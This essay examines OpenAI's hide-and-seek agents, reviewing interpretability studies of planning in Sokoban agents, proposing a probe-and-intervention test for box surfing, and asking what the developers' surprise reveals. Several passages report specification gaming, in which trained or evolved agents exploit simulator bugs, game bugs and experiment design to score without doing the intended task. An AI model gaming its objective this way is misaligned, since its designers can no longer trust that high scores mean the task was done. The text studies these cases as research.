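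The seeker heads for the ramp 98% of the time when $a$ is 1 and 2% of the time when $a$ is −1. Because $b$ always equals $a$ in ordinary games, a probe that reads only $b$ predicts the seeker's movements just as well as one that reads $a$. Recording more ordinary games wouldn't distinguish the two probes. Similarly, the original CoinRun levels couldn't show whether the agent had learned to go to the coin or to the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

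A researcher can separate the effects of the two numbers by changing them. If they set $b$ to −1 and leave $a$ at 1, the seeker still heads for the ramp 98% of the time. If they set $a$ to −1, it does so only 2% of the time. Altering the activity is the stronger test because the researcher chooses what changes and holds everything else fixed, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the alteration.

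### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a family of Sokoban-playing agents called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), whose memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Like the hide-and-seek agents, they are *model-free*, meaning they have no separate component for predicting what their actions will do. Yet they solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggests that they might plan.

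Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It has to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. The researchers tested these conditions in turn:

1. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. The correct answers came from the rest of each recorded game.
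2. They drew the predictions on the board as arrows and watched how they changed.
3. They altered the network's activity to see whether the agent would follow a different plan.

The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers stored for one square at one layer, yet did far better than probes that read the board itself. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent seemed to abandon a route that looked promising but wouldn't work and switch to a longer one. By altering the network's activity, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

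In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a more direct way to read the plans in a DRC network. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of them store parts of the future route. For example, high activity at a square in one channel means that a box there will move right.

To test this, they erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous time step but let the network recompute those channels from its current observation, so the agent could still react to the present. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of route channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

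They also tried to change the move the agent was about to make, over a set of 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers altered | How often the agent moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels for future box movements | 86.3% |
| Box movements, altered by means of a probe | 82.5% |
| Channels for the agent's own future path | 53.2% |
| The agent's path, altered by means of a probe | 20.7% |

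The highest score is the weakest evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the next move. Changing them shows that they control that move, but not what the agent planned to do after it. Low scores are also easy to misread. The channels for the agent's path matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Someone who had tried only the probe for the agent's path might have concluded from the 20.7% that the network hardly used this information, but a better way of altering it worked more than twice as often.

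Some of the channels store moves that the agent will make much later. When two boxes were going to cross the same square in different directions, the network stored the second move in a long-term channel and transferred it to a short-term one after the first box had passed. Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they made the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

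Even this analysis is partial. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they examined only one network closely. They used a simpler, automatic labelling method to check that four others worked in a similar way.

### Why hide-and-seek would be harder

Sokoban agents are convenient to study because their memory has the same layout as the board. The memory of Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents doesn't have this kind of layout, because the network pools information about all the objects in view before passing it to a 256-unit LSTM. A researcher therefore can't find a particular box's position by looking in a fixed place in the memory.

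The 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, which builds on the work of Bush and colleagues, shows how much the layout can matter. In a 9-by-7 grid, a linear probe read one agent's information about its partner's hidden intention. The same approach failed in more complicated tasks such as the cooking game Overcooked, which the post attributes to a mismatch with the network's architecture.

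Probing has at least proved practical with a different kind of hide-and-seek agent, one that receives images. For *Visual Hide and Seek*, researchers trained classifiers on the hiders' internal features to tell whether a seeker was in the image and whether the seeker could see the hider.

### A proposed test of box surfing

The experiment proposed here would test whether a seeker dragging a box to a locked ramp already has some representation of the ride to the fort. No source reports that anyone has tried it. The recordings would look the same if the seeker were instead reacting at each step, dragging a loose box towards any ramp, climbing the ramp when a box is beside it, and grabbing and pushing whenever it is on top of a box.

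OpenAI's training could have produced a seeker that foresees the box ride or one that doesn't. With the settings Baker and colleagues list, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 90% of its value ($0.998^{50} \approx 0.90$), so the early steps are worth learning. But the policy can learn them without foreseeing the ride. A separate value network can learn that a seeker with a box beside a ramp is likely to score soon, and training then strengthens the actions that led there. Training also traces the effects of the LSTM's memory back over only ten time steps, so it doesn't directly train the policy to hold a plan for 50.

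The test needs an arena in which remembering the fort's location isn't enough to predict the ride. The researcher could put a locked ramp at one edge and the fort straight across from it, with a wall in between. Gaps at the left and right ends of the wall would give the seeker two equally long routes. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. *Recording.* A trained policy that already surfs plays many games in this arena with its weights frozen. From each game with a ride, the researcher saves the 256 numbers that the LSTM carries forward, taken 20 steps before the seeker climbs the ramp, and notes whether it later rode left or right.
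2. *Probe.* A linear probe learns to predict the side from those numbers and is then tested on games it hasn't seen.
3. *Control.* A more flexible classifier tries to predict the side from the complete physical state of the arena at the same moment, including every position, angle and speed. If it does as well as the probe, the side may simply follow from where everything is.
4. *Alteration.* The researcher returns the simulator to a saved moment, changes the memory so that the probe predicts the other side, and lets the game continue.

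If $c$ is the memory, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ its constant, the probe's score is $s = w\cdot c + b$, where a positive score means left and a negative one right. The smallest change that exactly reverses the score is

$$c' = c - \frac{2s}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The researcher should run each version many times. Suppose the unaltered seeker rides left in 85 of 100 continuations, the altered one does so in 24, and one whose memory is changed by the same amount in a random direction does so in 82. The effect would then clearly come from the information the probe found, not from disturbing the memory in general.

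| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The memory predicts the side no better than the physical state does | The test has found no sign of the route. The seeker may only be reacting, or the probe may be too simple |
| The memory predicts the side better, but altering it changes nothing | The information is there, but the seeker doesn't use it, or uses another copy |
| After the alteration, the seeker turns or drops the box at once | The probe has found a signal that controls present movement |
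| The seeker finishes the drag and the climb, then rides the other way | The seeker had stored something about the ride before it began, and used it |

The last result would be the most informative, but it could also occur if the memory only recorded which side the seeker had come from and this influenced its later route out of habit. The researcher could check by blocking the left gap with a locked box while the seeker is dragging its own box and can see the gap. If the seeker is planning, the probe's prediction should switch to the right before the ride begins, much as the Sokoban agent replaced a route that wouldn't work. If the memory only records where the seeker came from, the prediction should stay the same.

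A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the seeker might represent reaching the fort without choosing a side until it is on top of the box.

### Looking inside before the behaviour exists

OpenAI's researchers could not have counted on this kind of analysis to warn them about box surfing. A checkpoint saved when they believed ramp defence was the last strategy might not have contained any representation of box surfing. Its network probably encoded the positions of boxes and ramps, but the agents needed those for nearly everything they did, so finding them would not have pointed to box surfing. The rule that lets an agent push itself along while off the ground was in the simulator's code, and it would have been easier to find there than in the network's weights.

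Probes found little trace of many chess concepts in AlphaZero before about 32,000 training steps, so a finished network isn't a reliable guide to its early checkpoints. It isn't a reliable guide to other training runs either. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on one choice for Black in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave a particular reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

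Internal analysis might be more useful after the first lucky ride but before surfing is common enough for viewers to notice. After a few successful rides, the value network might begin to predict unusually high rewards for a seeker on top of a loose box. A researcher could regularly collect the situations whose predicted reward had risen most since the last checkpoint and watch what happened next. This could reveal surfing even if nobody had thought of it beforehand, but only after some seeker had done it.

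## What the developers' surprise says about their understanding

Box surfing surprised OpenAI's team, even though they wrote the rule that makes it possible. Their surprise could mean that they didn't understand the agents they had trained, but it could also have come from the arena or from the strategies that training produced there.

### What the team expected

According to Quanta Magazine, the programmers predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, and none of the first four strategies surprised them. They may not have predicted all four, since people can be unsurprised by something they never thought about. But they had probably considered ramp use, because they put two ramps in every arena and a ramp has few uses besides climbing.

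The developers had wrongly believed that ramp defence would be the last strategy. Bowen Baker told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge". OpenAI also admitted in its post that "we did not know our environment supported" some of the six strategies. Box surfing is the only one that clearly fits this description. Surf defence needs only the lock action, which the team had designed, though the hiders now had a reason to use it on spare boxes.

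*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also reports two surprises outside the main game. One was the corner trap in the food protection game. The other was that the stage 1 policy scored about as well as later policies on the construction tests.

All these accounts date from after the events. The researchers didn't publish a list of predictions made before training, so readers have to rely on what the researchers remembered expecting.

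### The arena, the training and the network

A developer may fail to understand what the environment permits, what agents will learn to do in it, or how the trained network produces its behaviour. The team's surprises were mostly about the first two.

| Surprise | What the team misjudged | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers surfed on boxes | The environment | The team didn't know that an agent could ride a box |
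| Ramp defence wasn't the last strategy | The environment | Seekers had a way in that the team hadn't noticed |
| Hiders threw ramps away, and seekers launched themselves off ramps | The environment | The simulator allowed movements that the team hadn't intended |
| Hiders ran away for good | Training | Nothing stopped agents from leaving, but the team probably didn't expect hiders to keep running |
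| Hiders trapped seekers in a corner and never built the large fort | Training | The team expected a different use of the boxes to win |
| The stage 1 policy did as well as later ones on the construction tests | The network | Learning to build had added nothing that helped on these tests |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Even if the team had known that agents could ride boxes, it might have doubted that seekers would learn the whole sequence. The large fort may have been impossible to build with the boxes available, in which case the team misjudged the environment there too.

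A simple calculation shows how much a surprise like box surfing reveals about each kind of ignorance. Suppose, with invented figures, that teams who know everything their arena permits meet such a surprise in 10% of projects, and other teams in 80%. If both kinds of team are equally common, the probability that a surprised team didn't know its arena is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.10}\approx 0.89$$

Now compare teams that can read their networks with teams that can't. The two rates should be much closer, because no surfing network existed when the team formed its expectations. If the rates are 75% and 80%, the probability that a surprised team couldn't read its network is

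$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.75}\approx 0.52$$

This is barely above the initial 50%. OpenAI's researchers may well have been unable to interpret their network, but box surfing is weak evidence of that.

A lack of surprise is also poor evidence of understanding. When OpenAI trained with batches of 16,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defence. A team limited to batches of that size would have seen at most three strategies, none of them surprising, but it would have known no more about its arena than OpenAI did.

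### Simple systems that surprised their makers

Systems with no hidden mechanism can also surprise people who know exactly how they work. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère discuss Langton's ant in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. This program moves a marker, the "ant", one cell at a time over a grid of black and white cells. If the ant lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant ends up building a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. Anyone can check each move by hand, but the highway isn't obvious from the two rules.

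Learning systems can be almost as simple. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by copying, varying and selecting them. In one case, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted to know whether evolution would produce a well-known design in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot towards the light.

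Some of the evolved robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Basic geometry helps explain the loops. If $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the wheel speeds and $d$ is the distance between the wheels, the robot turns at a rate of

$$\omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{d}$$

The robot drives straight at a light only if both wheels turn at the same speed when the two sensors give the same reading. If one connection is a little stronger than the other, the robot keeps turning. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible controllers made the robot spin, and only a tiny share produced the well-known design. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

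The researchers could read every connection in these controllers, but they had misjudged which controllers evolution was likely to find, much as OpenAI misjudged what hiders would do in the food protection game.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The collection can't show how often such surprises happen, but one clear case is enough to show that they can happen without a large or unreadable network.

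### Expected results from unknown mechanisms

Developers can also get the behaviour they wanted without knowing how the system produces it. The same collection includes Adrian Thompson's experiment with a chip that a program can rewire. Thompson evolved a circuit on the chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly.

Thompson was surprised when he examined the circuit. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had been affecting the rest electromagnetically. If he had looked only at the test results, he would not have been surprised, and he would have badly misunderstood how his circuit worked.

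Fort building may be a similar case. The team predicted it and saw it happen, but nobody has published an account of how the network determines where a box should go or when a fort is complete. The hiders did not benefit from their experience on the shelter test, which suggests that the network learned something different from what viewers assumed. OpenAI's researchers therefore had more to explain about how the network produced the behaviour they had predicted than their surprise at box surfing would suggest.

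Baker and colleagues explain in two sentences how box surfing is possible, using only the rules for moving and grabbing. They didn't have to examine the network's internals to do this. Their explanation covers the physics but not how the network produces the behaviour.

### Surprise depends on the observer

Artificial life is the study of lifelike systems that people build in computers, robots and other media. Its researchers often call a behaviour *emergent* when it arises from simple interactions that nobody designed to produce it. Ronald and colleagues worried that their colleagues used the word too freely, sometimes in place of an explanation. In 1999 they proposed a test with three conditions:

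1. *Design.* A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. *Observation.* An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
3. *Surprise.* The link between the two descriptions isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

In hide-and-seek, the language of design includes forces, grabs, locks and rewards, while the language of observation includes forts, defence and surfing. Every strategy meets the first two conditions, so the result depends on the third, surprise.

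Ronald and colleagues care less about the observer's initial surprise than about how easily the observer can resolve it by connecting the two descriptions. In 1987, simulated flocks of birds that followed three steering rules seemed a clear case of emergence. By the time Ronald and colleagues proposed their test, the technique was so common in computer graphics that they thought one could argue it no longer passed. They rejected a wall-following robot because anyone who knew that it both sought walls and avoided obstacles could work out that it would follow walls.

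By this standard, box surfing was emergent for OpenAI's team when it appeared, but less so once they had explained it. Surf defence is like the wall-following robot, since anyone who knows about surfing and locks can predict it. Fort building was not emergent for the team, who had predicted it, but it might be for someone who had never seen reinforcement learning.

Making emergence depend on who is watching may seem odd, but it is useful for judging the developers because it treats surprise as a mismatch between a person's expectations and the system's behavior. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who see emergence this way should write down their expectations beforehand. If OpenAI had done so, readers could check whether the team predicted ramp use or merely found it unremarkable.

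Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work and asked whether it should surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft. Programs trained by reinforcement learning, including one from OpenAI, had already invented strategies in those video games. Igor Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek was different because its agents had room to grow and taught themselves to make their own tools.

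Mordatch's reply is about what the agents learned, whereas Jaśkowski complained mainly about the method. Jaśkowski has a good point there, since the team used standard algorithms and had reason to expect unfamiliar strategies of some kind. But nobody could have predicted box surfing in particular from the Dota results.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) call this situation, in which engineers expect to be surprised within certain limits, "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. Their example is a hypothetical garbage-collecting robot that picks up 72% of the litter it finds. Its designer wanted a robot that cleaned offices and got one, but is still amazed because they can't explain its success in terms of its sensors and motors.

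Box surfing was also a different kind of surprise from Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol at Go. Experts knew the move was legal but were astonished that it was good. OpenAI's team didn't know that riding a box was possible.

### Was the mistake in the specification?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the best support for a narrow reading of the surprise. It collects around 60 cases in which an AI system did what its designers literally asked for but not what they wanted. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead.

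Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They count the training environment as part of the specification. When an agent exploits a simulator bug, they say, the underlying problem is a false assumption the designers made about the simulator, often without realising it.

In box surfing, the reward worked as intended, because a surfing seeker does find hiders. The developers wrongly assumed that an agent must be on the floor to move itself. They could correct this by changing one rule, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

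But a mistake in the specification doesn't show that the developers understood the network, since they could write a faulty task and also fail to understand the policy that training produces. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that the problem will grow, because a better algorithm may find an intricate solution to the same specification that a weaker one would miss. OpenAI's results with different batch sizes fit this argument, because the arena always allowed box surfing but the agents could learn it only with well-resourced training.

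### Amodei's broader claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for a broader reading in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay about generative AI: "We do not understand how our own AI creations work". Ordinary software, he writes, does things because a person programmed them in. Developers of generative AI choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the model develop during training. He compares this to growing a plant, and concludes that developers can't meaningfully predict some harmful behaviours or rule them out.

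Nobody programmed the hide-and-seek agents to build forts or surf on boxes. Training produced these behaviors by adjusting the large set of numbers that makes up their network. The team can't tell from the arena's rules what the network responds to, and they would need to know that to predict whether a trained seeker would still surf in an unfamiliar building or could be tricked into ignoring a hider.

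Box surfing is still a weak example for Amodei's argument. He attributes unpredictability to mechanisms that nobody can read, whereas here the team overlooked the consequences of a rule it had written itself. In a footnote, he also lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, economies and cellular automata. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change by simple rules, much like the grid in Langton's ant, and anyone can read those rules. Opacity is therefore only one reason people fail to predict what a system will do.

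Language models provide better evidence for the broad reading. In 2023, Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reported that the models' ability to do tasks they weren't directly trained for had surprised even sceptical researchers. To explain that ability, researchers have to study the training data and the network rather than look for an overlooked rule in a physics simulator, so their surprise is more likely to reflect ignorance of the network itself.

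In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved neural networks to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks scored well, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to reverse whatever had happened last time. Although the scores suggested that the networks were learning, how few connections they had showed that something was wrong. This supports Amodei's case for studying mechanisms, even though the mistake was in the experiment's design.

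### Could the team have foreseen box surfing?

The team could probably have discovered that boxes can be ridden by examining the action rules. An agent may be on the floor, on a ramp, on a box or in the air, and it may be holding nothing, the object beneath it, another box or another ramp. There are at most 16 combinations, some of them impossible. A programmer could place an agent in each possible one, apply a push and see what moves. In one of these tests, a seeker would be standing on a box it is holding, and the box would slide away with the seeker on top.

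The designers had a reason to test whether agents could ride boxes, because they had included ramps and knew that agents would leave the floor. But the test would have shown only that riding was possible. The designers would still have had to realise that a seeker could use a locked ramp to get onto a box, and that agents would eventually learn the whole sequence through training.

Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. This doesn't rule out predictions about a particular rule. For example, the force diagram for box surfing takes only a few lines. But the result suggests that we shouldn't expect to derive every strategy in advance from a description of the arena.

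Playing by hand would have been a less reliable way to find the exploit than testing the rules. A person controlling a seeker might have tried riding a box, but would first have needed a ramp in the right place to get onto it. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm found an unknown bug in the video game *Q\*bert*. Exploiting it raised the record score for AI players from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

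Neither method would have found every exploit. The rules don't reveal errors in the contact calculation, which depend on speeds, angles and time steps. The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an exploit similar to ramp throwing, in which simulated soft robots shrank to a few cells because the simulator used longer time steps for small bodies. The robots then sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Baker and colleagues cite this collection when they call for ways to prevent unwanted behaviour. So by the time they published, they knew that agents often exploit simulators, but this didn't tell them which flaws their own simulator had.

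Correcting one flaw may expose another. When physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. They changed their model to forbid this, and the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

An automatic search for unusual behaviour might have helped more than reading the rules or playing. One such algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution it finds for each combination of features that the researchers choose. Antoine Cully and colleagues used it to find ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, and the features they chose were how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a way: the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

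For hide-and-seek, one feature could have been how far a seeker travels without touching the floor. A search for high values might have found a seeker riding a box before hiders learned ramp defence. But this feature and the 16 combinations above are easier to suggest now, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look more predictable than they were. A designer in 2019 would also have had to think of many features that revealed nothing useful.
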